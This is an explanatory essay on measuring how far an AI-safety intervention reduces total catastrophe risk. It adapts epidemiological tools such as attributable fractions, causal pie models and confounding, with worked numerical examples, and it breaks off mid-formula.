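# Estimating how much one safety intervention lowers the total risk of AI catastrophe

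## What is being estimated, and the measures used

Researchers, companies and governments have proposed many measures, or *interventions*, to reduce the chance that artificial intelligence (AI) causes a catastrophe, such as deaths on a vast scale or the permanent loss of human control over civilization. A funder with one grant to give, a laboratory with a limited safety budget or a regulator drafting a rule has to choose among these interventions. To choose well, they need to know how much an intervention would change the *total risk*, which is the probability that an AI catastrophe happens by any route within a stated period. A *route* is one way the catastrophe can happen, such as takeover by a misaligned system or misuse of a stolen one.

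Knowing how large the total risk is does not answer that question. Thornley (2026), in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, separates the size of the risk (the "p(doom)" of the title) from the probability that a particular action averts the disaster. A disaster can be very likely even when any one actor has almost no influence over it. The quantity to estimate is therefore the difference in total risk between the *baseline*, which lacks the intervention, and the same world with the intervention added.

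Showing that a measure lowers the risk from one pathway to catastrophe does not establish how much it lowers the total risk. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) describe several pathways, including autonomous misalignment, harmful human use and competitive deployment. They argue that blocking an essential step lowers the risk from one pathway, but that anyone making a claim about overall risk must also examine the others. For example, if a measure halves the risk from a pathway that accounts for a fifth of the total, the total falls by about a tenth, and by less if some of the risk moves to another pathway.

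Interventions fall into three groups. Alignment measures concern what AI systems aim at. One example is a training method that makes a model less likely to deceive its developers. Security measures concern who can access or steal the systems. For example, a laboratory might keep a model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) on machines from which no single employee can copy them. Governance measures are rules and agreements on building and using AI, such as a law that requires outside testing before release.

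### Four ways to state one reduction

Suppose an intervention lowers the total risk from 20% to 15%. An analyst can report this as an absolute reduction of 5 percentage points or a relative reduction of 25%. The *risk ratio*, which is the risk with the intervention divided by the risk without it, is 0.75. The analyst can also report that *survival*, the chance of getting through the period without a catastrophe, rises from 80% to 85%. All four statements are correct, but they leave rather different impressions.

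| Total risk | Absolute reduction | Relative reduction | Risk ratio | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% to 15% | 5 points | 25% | 0.75 | 80% to 85% |
| 0.4% to 0.3% | 0.1 points | 25% | 0.75 | 99.6% to 99.7% |
| 98% to 96% | 2 points | 2% | 0.98 | 2% to 4% |

A relative reduction is a poor guide when the reader does not know the starting risk. The top two rows have the same relative reduction and risk ratio, yet the first removes fifty times as much probability of catastrophe. That difference matters most when deciding how much to spend. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, starts from the roughly 10 million dollars at which American policymakers value a life, and infers that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth 100,000 dollars per person. By the same arithmetic, if the catastrophe would kill everyone, the reduction in the top row is worth 500,000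 dollars per person and the reduction in the second row is worth 10,000 dollars.

Survival figures can mislead when risk is very high or very low. In the bottom row, the intervention doubles the chance of survival but removes only about 2% of the risk, so an advocate could accurately cite the first figure and a sceptic the second. When risk is low, survival figures understate the effect, and even eliminating a 0.4% risk barely changes the chance of survival.

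Absolute reductions have a different weakness, which is that people who disagree about the baseline will have trouble agreeing on them. Someone who puts the total risk at 3% cannot accept that anything lowers it by 5 percentage points, but might accept that an intervention removes a quarter of it. Epidemiologists probably keep both kinds of measure for this reason. *The Difference between the Population Attributable Risk and the Potentioal Impact Fraction* (Askari and Namayandeh, 2020) assigns relative measures to the study of causes, where they show the strength of an association, and absolute measures to prevention. The wording of an estimate can also be ambiguous. "A 5% reduction" from 20% may mean a fall to 15% or to 19%, unless the writer specifies "percentage points" or "of the risk".

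Some writers on AI risk measure risk reduction in very small absolute units. The forum post *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* uses microdooms, each a one-in-a-million reduction in the probability of existential catastrophe. One of its models assumes that a workforce of 350 has lowered the risk by 10 percentage points in total, and estimates that a typical member has averted 10 to 270 microdooms. The unit makes small contributions visible, but the accuracy of the estimate depends on the assumed 10-point reduction.

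The choice of measure can also change a ranking. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts on 24 AI risks. The experts estimated the probability that risks within their own expertise would lead to a catastrophe by 2030, for example more than a million deaths or more than 100 billion dollars in losses. For dangerous AI capabilities, the average estimate fell from 21.5% under business as usual to 12% with "pragmatic mitigations". For competitive dynamics, the race among developers and states, it fell from 16.6% to 7%. The two reductions are almost equal in percentage points, at 9.5 and 9.6, but the relative reduction is 44% for dangerous capabilities and 58% for competitive dynamics.

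The panel never estimated the chance that at least one of the 24 risks ends in catastrophe, so neither fall is an effect on the total risk. Each fall is also the effect of a package of policies rather than a single intervention. Saeri and colleagues kept the description of the mitigations brief and acknowledge that different experts may have imagined different packages.

### Fractions from epidemiology

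Epidemiologists have a standard measure, the *attributable fraction*, for the share of a disease's cases that would disappear if one of its causes were absent. *Estimating and displaying population attributable fractions using the R package* (Ferguson and O'Connell, 2024) explains it with an imaginary Ireland that matches the real one except that nobody smokes. If the attributable fraction of heart failure due to smoking is 12%, the imaginary country has 12% fewer cases of heart failure than the real one.

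Morton Levin introduced the best-known formula for it in 1953, in work on smoking and lung cancer:

$$\text{attributable fraction} = \frac{p(RR-1)}{1+p(RR-1)}$$

Here *p* is the share of the population with the harmful factor, and *RR* is the risk ratio, the risk of people with the factor divided by the risk of people without it. If the risk without the factor is *B*, the factor adds *pB*(*RR* − 1) to the population's risk, which makes the total *B* + *pB*(*RR* − 1). Dividing the added risk by the total cancels *B* and gives the formula.

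A safety intervention is protective, so *RR* lies below 1, and two further measures become useful. The *prevented fraction* looks back. It is the share of the cases that would have occurred without the protection and that the protection, at its present coverage, has already stopped:

$$\text{prevented fraction} = p(1-RR)$$

The *preventable fraction* looks forward. It is the share of the cases still occurring that would disappear if everyone had the protection:

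$$\text{preventable fraction} = \frac{(1-p)(1-RR)}{1-p(1-RR)}$$

The denominator of the prevented fraction is the number of cases that would occur without the protection, while the denominator of the preventable fraction is the number that occur in the world as it is.

Suppose half the people in a town of 1,000 take a protective drug, so *p* = 0.5. The disease strikes 25% of those who do not take it and 15% of those who do, so *RR* = 0.6. There are 125 cases among those without the drug and 75 among those with it, or 200 in total. If nobody took the drug, there would be 250 cases, so the drug has prevented 50 of 250, or 20%. If everyone took it, there would be 150, so 50 of the present 200 cases, or 25%, are still preventable. Levin's formula gives the same 25% if the analyst treats *lacking* the drug as the harmful factor, with a risk ratio of 25/15. *Attributable fraction and related measures*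 (Suzuki and Yamamoto, 2023) points out that, in general, the preventable fraction is the attributable fraction with the two groups swapped.

A third percentage is the reduction in risk among the people who take the drug, which is 1 − *RR*, or 40% here. Vaccine makers call this figure efficacy, and it can differ greatly from the effect on a population. *Counterfactual-Based Prevented and Preventable Proportions* (Yamada and Kuroki, 2017) repeats a textbook example in which 40% of a population has had a vaccine and the disease strikes 10% of the unimmunized but 2% of the immunized. Efficacy is 80%, yet the programme has prevented only 32% of cases, and wider coverage could still prevent 71% of those that remain. A developer who reports that a safeguard "cuts risk by 80%" is most likely quoting an efficacy, and the safeguard's effect on total risk depends on how widely others use it.

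If an intervention does harm, *RR* exceeds 1 and the prevented fraction is negative. In *Causal attribution fractions, and the attribution of smoking and BMI*, Webster (2022) interprets a small negative fraction as a modest change in the number of cases in the opposite direction, but considers large negative fractions meaningless because they have no lower bound. Webster avoids this problem by defining the exposure as whichever condition raises the risk.

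### From many cases to one event

All these formulas require counts of cases, and there have been no AI catastrophes to count. Climate scientists have faced a similar difficulty with individual heat waves and floods, so they use probabilities instead. *On the importance of tail assumptions in climate extreme event attribution* (2025) describes how they compare the probability of an extreme event in the observed climate with its probability in a counterfactual climate without human emissions and land-use change. *DADA* (2015), another paper on weather attribution, gives the resulting fraction of attributable risk as 1 − *p*₀/*p*₁, where *p*₁ is the probability in the actual world and *p*₀ the probability in the world without the cause.

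The town example applies to AI risk in the same way. Suppose the total risk is 25% without a certain safeguard and 15% if AI companies adopt it. The coverage *p* is now the probability that the safeguard will be in place without further effort from whoever is considering it. At *p* = 0.5, the total risk is 20%. Making adoption certain lowers the risk by 5 points to 15%, the reduction in the top row of the table, and the preventable fraction is again 25%. A funder who claims the full 10 points between 25% and 15% ignores the 50% chance that the safeguard would have been adopted anyway. If the grant only raises the chance of adoption from 50% to 60%, it lowers the total risk by 1 point.

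However, the inputs are much weaker than in the climate case. Climate scientists can run a physical model many times with and without the emissions and count how often the event occurs. Nobody has a comparable simulator for AI development, and we will observe at most one of the two worlds, either with the intervention or without it. The numbers 25%, 15% and 0.5 are all judgements. Saeri and colleagues state that their percentages summarize expert belief and are not calibrated frequencies. Putting such judgements through a formula usefully makes them consistent with one another but adds no evidence.

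The formulas also depend on an assumption that is easy to miss in the new setting. Suzuki and Yamamoto show that Levin's formula holds only if people with the harmful factor would, without it, have had the same risk as everyone else. *Bias assessment and correction for Levin's population attributable fraction* (Ferguson, Alvarez and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of a constructed population in which people with high blood pressure also exercise less. Removing high blood pressure would prevent 20% of the disease in that population, but Levin's formula gives 18.4%.

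With AI safeguards the error could be much larger, because careful companies are more likely to adopt them and are less dangerous to begin with. Suppose a careful future and a careless one are equally likely, and the risk without the safeguard is 10% in the first and 40% in the second, so the average is still 25%. The safeguard still multiplies the risk by 0.6 wherever companies use it, but they use it only in the careful future, where it lowers the risk to 6%. The total risk is then the average of 6% and 40%, or 23%. The safeguard has prevented 8% of the risk, whereas the simple formula gives 20% for the same *p* and *RR*. About 35% of the remaining risk is still preventable, compared with 25% under the formula.

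A safeguard's effect on the total risk depends on how much of that risk lies in the futures where the safeguard is in place, which can't be determined by counting those futures. Gonçalves and Suzuki (2026), in *Effect Modification and Its Impact on Preventable and Attributable Fractions*, prove the corresponding result for populations, that the overall fraction is an average over subgroups, weighted by each subgroup's share of the cases. In their example, the highest-risk half of the participants carries 66% of the weight. An intervention can therefore work well in futures that were already fairly safe and still lower the total risk only slightly.

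Suzuki and Yamamoto explain that a positive attributable fraction, even with the right inputs, gives only a lower bound on the share of cases that an exposure helped to cause, because an exposure can contribute to an illness that would have occurred anyway. In the same way, a stolen model could contribute to a catastrophe that another route would have brought about within the same period. It is therefore a mistake to treat the fraction as the probability that an exposure caused a particular plaintiff's illness, which courts have wanted to know. Greenland and Robins (1988) note in *Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions* that people have done so.

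The fractions of risk that different interventions would remove need not sum to 100%. Suppose analysts estimate that better alignment would remove 60% of the total risk, better security 50% and better governance 40%. These add up to 150%, but all three may be correct, because a catastrophe that needs several conditions at once can be prevented by removing any one of them, and so can count under more than one intervention. Adding the figures therefore doesn't give the combined effect of all three interventions, and no single figure is an intervention's share of the credit.

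## Fix the outcome, the period and the comparison

A claim such as "better security would remove half of the total risk" is ambiguous unless its author specifies which outcome counts as a catastrophe, the end date, and the alternative used for comparison. These choices can change the estimate more than any disagreement about how well the intervention works.

### Which outcome counts

Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish three permanent outcomes. Extinction means no humans remain. Irreversible collapse means humanity permanently loses the capacity to sustain or rebuild a viable civilization, though people may survive. Permanent disempowerment means people lose meaningful influence over civilization's direction and have no realistic way to regain it, even if they remain numerous and prosperous. The three can overlap, so adding their probabilities overstates the chance that at least one happens.

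Other researchers set a threshold of damage instead. Saeri and colleagues used a million deaths, 100 billion dollars in damage, or harm on a similar scale to things like democratic norms. Their panel gave each of the 24 risks a more than 5% chance of causing that much harm by 2030, even with mitigations. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments with stricter definitions, such as 800 million deaths, produced estimates between 0.01% and 0.35% for the same date.

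Those groups had different members as well as different definitions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives a cleaner comparison, from a survey in May and June 2026 that asked one panel about several outcomes. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do 100 billion dollars of damage by the end of 2050. For an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the median by 2050 was 1% if AI progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid. Even assuming rapid progress, the estimate for the stricter threshold was about twelve times smaller.

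Once everyone answers the same question, any remaining disagreement is about how likely the outcome is. According to 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024), AI experts in one tournament gave a 3% chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100, while superforecasters, generalists with strong records of prediction, gave 0.38%.

The choice of outcome also affects which interventions look worthwhile. Saeri and colleagues' experts gave environmental harm a 12% chance of catastrophe with mitigations in place, the same as dangerous capabilities, and one of them pointed to the energy that large models consume. If environmental harm counts as a catastrophe, a rule about power supplies for data centres could lower the risk noticeably, but it would barely change the chance of extinction. Food reserves and independent communications could lower the chance of extinction by helping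 survivors rebuild, but they don't make the original disaster less likely.

An intervention can also change the mix of catastrophes that remain possible. Sienicki and Sienicki split the probability of a permanent outcome, *E*, as follows:

$$P(E) = P(C)\,(1-Q) + P(E \text{ without } C)$$

Here *C* is a civilization-scale catastrophe, and *Q* is the chance of avoiding all three permanent outcomes if *C* happens. The last term covers cases without *C*, such as a gradual loss of human control. They warn that a measure can make the world safer and still lower *Q*, if it mainly prevents catastrophes from which people would have recovered.

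Suppose that an infrastructure collapse and an AI takeover each have a 10% probability, that at most one of them happens, and that the last term is zero. Humanity would recover from 90% of the infrastructure collapses but only 30% of the takeovers. Suppose also that a new measure prevents 80% of the infrastructure collapses.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure collapse | 10% | 2% |
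| AI takeover | 10% | 10% |
| Either catastrophe | 20% | 12% |
| Chance of recovery after a catastrophe | 60% | 40% |
| Permanent loss | 8% | 7.2% |

The measure reduces the risk of catastrophe by 40%, but it reduces the risk of permanent loss by only 10%. Someone who looked only at the chance of recovery after a catastrophe would wrongly conclude that the measure had made things worse.

### The period, and prevention against postponement

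The *hazard* is the chance that a catastrophe happens in the next short interval, given that none has happened yet. If the monthly hazard is a constant *h*, the risk over *n* months is

$$1-(1-h)^n$$

A hazard of 1% a month gives a risk of 11.4% over a year. This is slightly below 12% because each month's hazard applies only if no catastrophe has happened in the earlier months.

Now suppose that an intervention permanently halves this hazard. Its apparent effect depends heavily on the period:

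| Period | Risk at 1% a month | Risk at 0.5% a month | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 11.4% | 5.8% | 49% |
| 10 years | 70.1% | 45.2% | 35% |
| 30 years | 97.3% | 83.5% | 14% |

The absolute reduction grows from 5.5 points to 25, then shrinks to 14. These figures all describe the same intervention, so anyone who reports that a measure "halves the danger" should say whether they mean the hazard or the risk over a period. Epidemiologists face the same problem. Greenland and Robins describe an exposure that halves everyone's remaining life and so doubles the death rate. Half the death rate is then due to the exposure, but over a period as long as the average unexposed lifetime, only 27% of the deaths are additional.

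A measure that only delays the danger can look like prevention if the period is short. Suppose companies will build a dangerous kind of system in January 2028, the hazard will be 1% a month for the following year, and the danger will then end. A moratorium delays the whole sequence by two years. The risk through the end of 2028 falls from 11.4% to zero, but the lifetime risk, counted over all future years, is still 11.4%.

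The lifetime risk falls only if something improves during the delay. If researchers use the two years to bring the hazard down to 0.7% a month, the lifetime risk falls to 8.1%, but it could rise if a less careful developer uses the time to catch up. An estimate of a moratorium's effect therefore depends mostly on what its author expects people to do during the delay.

Greenland and Robins give a medical version in which 24 former soldiers develop leukemia within 20 years of exposure to radiation from a nuclear test, six of them in the last five years. If the radiation brought every case forward by five years, it contributed to all 24, but only those six are additional cases, since the other 18 soldiers would have fallen ill within the 20 years anyway. Their more extreme example is rabies among Americans born in 1860. Rabies killed everyone who developed it, but all its victims would have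 died within 120 years anyway, so it caused no additional deaths over that period.

Delaying an AI catastrophe is valuable even if the lifetime risk stays the same, just as rabies is harmful even though everyone dies eventually. Two more years of life for everyone alive is an enormous benefit. When timing matters, Greenland and Robins recommend measuring it directly, for example as expected years of life lost. An analyst of a moratorium could report the expected years gained and the change in lifetime risk separately.

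Short periods also leave out the benefits of slow work. A research programme that starts to reduce risk in 2035 has no effect on the answer to a question that ends in 2030, such as the one Saeri and colleagues asked. An end date also makes it hard to judge whether an outcome is permanent because, as Sienicki and Sienicki point out, failure to recover by some date does not prove that recovery is impossible. Anyone estimating permanent disempowerment "by 2050" should specify whether 2050 is the deadline for losing control or the date for checking whether people have regained it.

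### The baseline

An intervention's *single effect* is the fall in total risk from adding it alone to the baseline. Greenland (2005), in *Epidemiologic measures and policy formulation*, explains that an effect is always a comparison between two actions, one of which may be doing nothing. Smoking a pack a day causes lung cancer compared with not smoking, but can prevent it compared with smoking two packs.

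"Nothing" is also ambiguous. Saeri and colleagues asked their experts to assume business as usual, meaning that organizations and governments continue their existing practices but add no new measures specific to AI. In its press release about the study, the University of Queensland (2026) described the same figures as the outlook "if no action is taken to reduce risk". The two baselines differ because companies already test their models and restrict some uses. Anyone who takes the press release literally will credit new measures with protection that existing ones already provide.

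Survey questions can also contain a baseline that is easy to miss. A 2023 survey asked AI researchers how likely it was that AI would cause extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and the mean answer was 16.2%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean of 50.5% from an audience at Harvard University that answered a similar question before the event. The later question added the condition "unimpeded". It is unclear how much that word contributed to the difference, because the audience was self-selected and AI had advanced in the meantime.

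For a decision, the useful baseline is usually what other people would do instead. Suppose the total risk is 20% with no institute for testing AI models, 16% with a national one, and 18% with a weaker one that a group of companies will set up if the government does not act. The national institute lowers the risk by 4 points compared with having no institute, but by only 2 points compared with what would really happen without it. An analyst who cannot predict what others will do can give a separate figure for each of several baselines, such as different levels of political will.

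The world before the intervention is a poor baseline. Rigaud, Buekers and colleagues (2024), in *The methodology of quantitative risk assessment studies*, insist on comparing two scenarios for the same population over the same period. In their example of a new road, comparing illness from air pollution before construction with illness ten years after it would mix the effect of the road with changes in vehicles. AI changes much faster than traffic. If the yearly risk would have risen from 2% to 6% and a law holds it at 4%, the law has removed a third of the risk, but a before-and-after comparison would make the law appear to have doubled it.

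### A measure that works, or an attempt that may fail

*What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?* explains that an attributable fraction assumes exposure ends "while nothing else changed". Policymakers can rarely arrange that. Greenland argues that policy estimates should concern actions people can take, such as running an anti-smoking campaign, because the effect of removing smoking altogether gives a "grossly overoptimistic" picture.

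The effect of removing a risk also depends on how it is removed. Greenland imagines a heavy smoker who develops lung cancer at 51 and dies of it at 54. Persuading him never to smoke would also have lowered his risk of heart disease, whereas if chemotherapy had cured the cancer, he might have died of a heart attack soon afterwards. Similarly, companies could reach a target of "no stolen AI models" through better security or by no longer building models worth stealing, and the second approach would also lower the risk of catastrophes that involve no theft.

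Suppose a law on outside testing would lower the total risk by 4 points if regulators enforced it well. A campaign raises the chance that the law passes from 20% to 30%, and regulators have a 50% chance of enforcing it well. The campaign then lowers the risk by 0.1 × 0.5 × 4, or 0.2 points. If a badly enforced law would raise the risk by 1 point, perhaps because it reassures people without protecting them, the campaign's effect falls to 0.15 points. Someone choosing between two draft laws might reasonably start from the 4 points, but a donor to the campaign needs to know the campaign's effect.

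### Worlds that adopt a measure and worlds that have it imposed

Comparing futures in which governments sign a treaty with futures in which they do not may overstate the treaty's effect, because the conditions that lead governments to sign could also make the future safer. Similarly, companies that adopt safeguards may be safer partly because they are careful.

Suppose that half of the possible worlds are alarmed about AI and half are complacent, and that a treaty cuts the risk by a quarter in both:

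| | Alarmed worlds | Complacent worlds |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all worlds | 50% | 50% |
| Risk without a treaty | 10% | 40% |
| Risk with a treaty | 7.5% | 30% |
| Share that adopts the treaty | 80% | 20% |

Among the worlds with a treaty, 80% are alarmed and 20% complacent, so their average risk is 0.8 × 7.5% + 0.2 × 30%, or 12%. Among the worlds without one, the proportions are reversed and the average risk is 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 40%, or 34%. The treaty seems to cut the risk by 65%.

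Most of that gap comes from the alarm. To isolate the treaty's effect, an analyst has to compare all worlds without it to all worlds with it. The risk is 25% if no world has a treaty (the average of 10% and 40%) and 18.75% if every world has one (the average of 7.5% and 30%). The treaty therefore lowers the risk by 6.25 percentage points, or a quarter.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced a notation for this distinction. *P*(*Y* | *X* = *x*) is the probability of *Y* in worlds where *X* happens to equal *x*, while *P*(*Y* | do(*X* = *x*)) is the probability if someone sets *X* to *x*. Webster uses Pearl's adjustment formula to estimate the effects of smoking and body weight on disease:

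$$P(Y \mid \mathrm{do}(X=x)) = \sum_z P(Y \mid X=x, Z=z)\,P(Z=z)$$

*Z* is the set of conditions that influence both *X* and *Y*, here whether a world is alarmed. The formula weights each kind of world by *P*(*Z* = *z*), its share of *all* worlds, which is 50% for each. The naive comparison instead uses *P*(*Z* = *z* | *X* = *x*), its share among worlds that made the same choice about the treaty, which gave the weights of 80% and 20%.

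The error can also run the other way. Suppose governments sign treaties mostly where the danger is greatest, so that 80% of the high-risk worlds adopt one and 20% of the low-risk worlds do. The average risk is then 25.5% with a treaty and 16% without, so a treaty that removes a quarter of the risk in every world appears to increase it. Health researchers see this pattern when a policy goes to the people who need it most. *Assessing the impact of natural policy experiments on socioeconomic inequalities in health* gives an invented example in which a city offers free medical care mainly in deprived neighbourhoods. The policy reaches half of the less educated residents and a quarter of the more educated, and poor health was already twice as common in the first group.

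A forecaster today would report a risk of 23%, which is the average of the 25% risk without the treaty and the 18.75% risk with it, weighted by the chance of adoption. For someone who could guarantee adoption, the relevant figure is the 4.25-point drop from 23% to 18.75%.

Even this figure assumes that an imposed treaty works as well as one that governments wanted. A complacent government might sign under pressure and then ignore the terms. If the treaty cut the risk in complacent worlds by only a tenth, the risk with a treaty everywhere would be 21.75%, and guaranteeing adoption would achieve much less. A campaign that turned complacent worlds into alarmed ones is a different intervention, which would lower the risk in those worlds from 38% to 8%, mostly through effects of alarm other than the treaty.

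### Checking someone else's estimate

Suppose an organization reports that its measure "cuts AI risk by 30%". These questions help to show what the figure is worth:

1. Which outcome does it refer to, and would the measure do as much against extinction as against a lesser disaster?
2. When does the period end? If a later end date makes most of the effect disappear, the measure mainly buys time.
3. What would other people have done without the measure?
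4. Does the figure allow for the chance that the measure is never adopted, or that nobody enforces it?
5. If the evidence compares those who adopted the measure with those who did not, what else differed between them?
6. Is it 30% of the total risk or of the risk from one route, and could another route cause the same catastrophe anyway?

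## Draw the sets of causes that produce a catastrophe together

To predict what several interventions will achieve together, an analyst needs to know which conditions combine to produce a catastrophe, not just what each intervention achieves alone. In 1976 the epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman published a way to set out such combinations, called the *sufficient-component cause model*. Epidemiologists still use it for diseases that need several causes at once.

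### How the model works

*Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (Rothman and Greenland, 2005) introduces the model with a light switch. For the light to come on, someone has to flip the switch, and the light also needs a working bulb, sound wiring and power. People think of the switch as the cause because the light comes on as soon as they flip it, but flipping it does nothing if a storm has brought down the power lines.

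Each of these conditions is a *component cause*. A *sufficient cause* is a set of component causes that together make the outcome inevitable, but would not if any one were missing. Rothman drew each sufficient cause as a pie with one component in each slice. The outcome occurs when the last slice is in place. A disease usually has several of these "causal pies". One might contain components A, B and C, another A, D and E, and a third B, D and F.

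Removing any one slice disables the whole pie, because a pie by definition contains only causes that are necessary for it to produce the outcome. In the lettered example, removing A disables the first two pies but not the third, so it prevents only some cases. A component can therefore be well worth removing even if it never causes the disease by itself and is absent from some cases. Smoking, for example, is an essential part of a great many lung cancer cases, even though many smokers never develop the disease and some non-smokers do.

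Prevention also does not require knowing the other components in the pie. Researchers usually know only some of them, and *Unraveling Causality* (Suzuki, 2025) explains that researchers normally include one slice for all the unspecified components that must also be present.

The components can act many years apart. Rothman and Greenland describe someone whose balance was damaged by an old head injury and who then slips on an icy path and breaks a hip. The injury and the ice belong to the same pie. A component can also be something that fails to stop the outcome. Rothman's definition of a cause, which Pearce and Vandenbroucke (2020) quote in *Educational note*, covers anything that "initiates or permits" the events leading to an effect. Lax rules on AI would count as a cause in this sense because they can permit a catastrophe.

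Phenylketonuria, an inherited disorder, is the standard medical example. The gene can cause severe intellectual disability, but only in people who eat more than a certain amount of phenylalanine, a component of protein. Since the disability needs both the gene and the diet, 100% of cases are due to the gene and 100% are due to the diet. Doctors cannot remove the gene, but they can prevent the disability by changing the child's diet. Greenland and Robins add that in a population where everyone ate little phenylalanine, the fraction due to the gene would be close to zero. The attributable fraction therefore describes a particular population and is not a fixed property of the gene.

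With smoking and asbestos, only some of the pies overlap. *On causal and preventive interdependence* (Pearce and Greenland, 2023) gives a hypothetical example of 1,000 people who smoke and work with asbestos, 35 of whom develop lung cancer. One case would have occurred without either exposure, 9 needed only the smoking, 4 needed only the asbestos, and 21 needed both. Removing smoking prevents 30 cases, or 86%, and removing asbestos prevents 25, or 71%. These percentages sum to 157%, but removing both exposures prevents 34 cases, or 97%. The sum is too high because it includes the 21 cases that needed both exposures twice.

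### One hundred possible futures

The same method works for AI risk if we replace patients with possible futures. Imagine 100 equally likely futures, 20 of which end in catastrophe within the chosen period, so the total risk is 20%. Interventions can target three component causes: a misaligned model, weak security and lax rules.

| Catastrophic futures | Component causes | What happens |
|---|---|---|
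| 8 | Misaligned model, lax rules | A company deploys the model and no rule prevents it |
| 4 | Misaligned model, weak security | The model escapes from the company's computers |
| 4 | Weak security, lax rules | A thief steals a model and no rule keeps the thief from running it |
| 4 | Other causes | None of the three interventions would help |

The numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic easy. Each set also has a slice for unknown causes. For instance, a deployed misaligned model might do no great harm unless it gains access to weapons or vital infrastructure. So some of the 80 safe futures could also have a misaligned model and lax rules, but lack whatever else the catastrophe needed.

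If each intervention works perfectly, alignment work removes the misaligned model, security work removes the weak security, and governance work removes the lax rules. Alignment work then prevents the catastrophe in the 8 futures of the first row and the 4 of the second. Security work prevents it in the second and third rows, and governance work prevents it in the first and third.

| Intervention | Catastrophes prevented | Share of the total risk | Risk that remains |
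|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | 12 | 60% | 8% |
| Security | 8 | 40% | 12% |
| Governance | 12 | 60% | 8% |
| Sum of the three single effects | 32 | 160% | |
| Joint effect of all three | 16 | 80% | 4% |

There are only 20 catastrophes, but the single effects sum to 32. Each of the 16 preventable catastrophes needs two of the three components, so either of two interventions could prevent it, and it counts twice in the sum but only once in the joint effect.

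Any two of the interventions would prevent all 16 catastrophes, because every preventable set contains at least one component that those two remove. No combination lowers the risk below 4%, because the catastrophes in the last four futures have other causes.

Such sums have no upper limit. *The causal pie model*, which applies Rothman's idea to biology, describes a household lamp that needs five things to shine and so has "500% causality".

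A faulty calculation can also make the sum of the separate effects exceed the joint effect. *Attributing the burden of cancer at work* (Erren and Morfeld, 2011) gives an example with two exposures that never occur in the same person. The first affects 20% of the population and doubles the risk of cancer, while the second affects 30% and triples it. Levin's formula gives attributable fractions of 16.7% and 37.5%, which sum to 54.2%, but removing both exposures would prevent only about 44% of cases.

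The gap comes from the formula, which leaves the cases due to one exposure out of the total when it calculates the fraction for the other. Overlap cannot explain the gap, because no case involves both exposures. A direct count gives 11% and 33%, which do add up to 44%. So if someone's estimates for several AI interventions sum to more than 100%, and nobody can name a catastrophe that appears more than once, the estimates probably contain a mistake.

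### False conclusions from the percentages

Even when one cause accounts for most of a disease, other causes can account for large shares too, because a single case can have several causes. People often overlook this. In the 1970s, scientists at the US National Institutes of Health suggested in an unpublished paper that exposures at work cause as much as 40% of cancer. Critics added up the shares due to other causes, such as smoking, diet and alcohol, and argued that much less than 40% was left for work. Rothman and Greenland accept that many scientists thought the 40% too high, but they call this argument against it fallacious because it assumes that each case of cancer has only one cause. In the 100 futures, alignment removes 60% of the risk and governance also removes 60%, so it would be the same mistake to argue that governance can remove at most the 40% left by alignment.

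Krieger (2017), in *Health Equity and the Fallacy of Treating Causes of Population Health*, finds this assumption in several influential works. In 1981 the epidemiologists Richard Doll and Richard Peto published a table of the causes of cancer whose best estimates added up to 97%. They knew that causes interact and warned readers not to add the figures, but many people still treated them as parts of a whole. Peto published almost the same estimates in 1985, but gave the total as "200 or more" and noted that the listed figures came to about 100 only by coincidence.

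Another error is to treat a share of the *differences* in risk as a share of the risk itself. Krieger discusses a 2015 article in *Science* which found that the number of stem-cell divisions in a tissue statistically explained about 65% of the variation in cancer risk among tissues. The article attributed this share to bad luck and only a third of the variation to environment or inheritance. Many people took this to mean that two thirds of cancer is due to chance.

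In reply, Weinberg and Zaykin imagined a new carcinogen that doubles the rate of every cancer. Half of all cases would then be due to the carcinogen, but the 65% would stay the same, because the risk in every tissue would have doubled. AI researchers could make a similar mistake by comparing companies. If all companies have the same lax rules, the rules cannot explain any of the differences between them, but stricter rules would prevent 12 of the 20 catastrophes in the example.

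It does not help to scale the percentages down until they sum to 100%. The single effects of 60%, 40% and 60% would become 37.5%, 25% and 37.5%, and a funder who took 37.5% as the effect of alignment would undervalue it by more than a third. (Dividing the 80% joint effect among the three interventions is a separate problem, with methods of its own.)

### What data can reveal about the sets

In medicine, researchers can measure how often a disease occurs among people with different exposures, but this rarely reveals which pies exist. Lee (2017), in *Sharp bounds on sufficient-cause interactions under the assumption of no redundancy*, considers two factors that each person either has or lacks. A study can measure the risk in four groups, which are people with neither factor, only the first, only the second, or both. These four risks are too few to determine nine unknown quantities, one for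 each possible kind of pie. There are nine kinds because a pie may require the presence of each factor, require its absence, or not involve it. With three levels of each factor, there are nine groups and sixteen kinds of pie.

If neither factor ever protects anyone, the nine kinds of pie reduce to four, which Lee regards as few enough to estimate. However, Pearce and Greenland show that very different causes can produce the same risks. In their smallest example, one person falls ill after either of two exposures, and a second person falls ill only after both. Each exposure alone makes one person ill, and both together make two people ill. The numbers would be the same if the first person were vulnerable only to the first exposure and the second person only to the second. The exposures work together only in the first version, but no measurement of average risk can distinguish the two versions.

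Data can still set limits. Suppose an analyst of the 100 futures knows only that 20 end in catastrophe at the baseline, 8 if alignment succeeds and 8 if governance succeeds. At most 16 of the 20 catastrophes could still happen after one intervention or the other. The remaining 4 or more must need both a misaligned model and lax rules, since either intervention alone would prevent them. The true number is 8, higher than this minimum, because the 4 futures with other causes end in catastrophe under either intervention and the 16 counts them twice.

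Lee derives a tighter lower limit, on the assumption that no two pies are completed at the same instant:

$$\text{lower limit} = 1-\frac{1-R_{12}}{(1-R_1)(1-R_2)}$$

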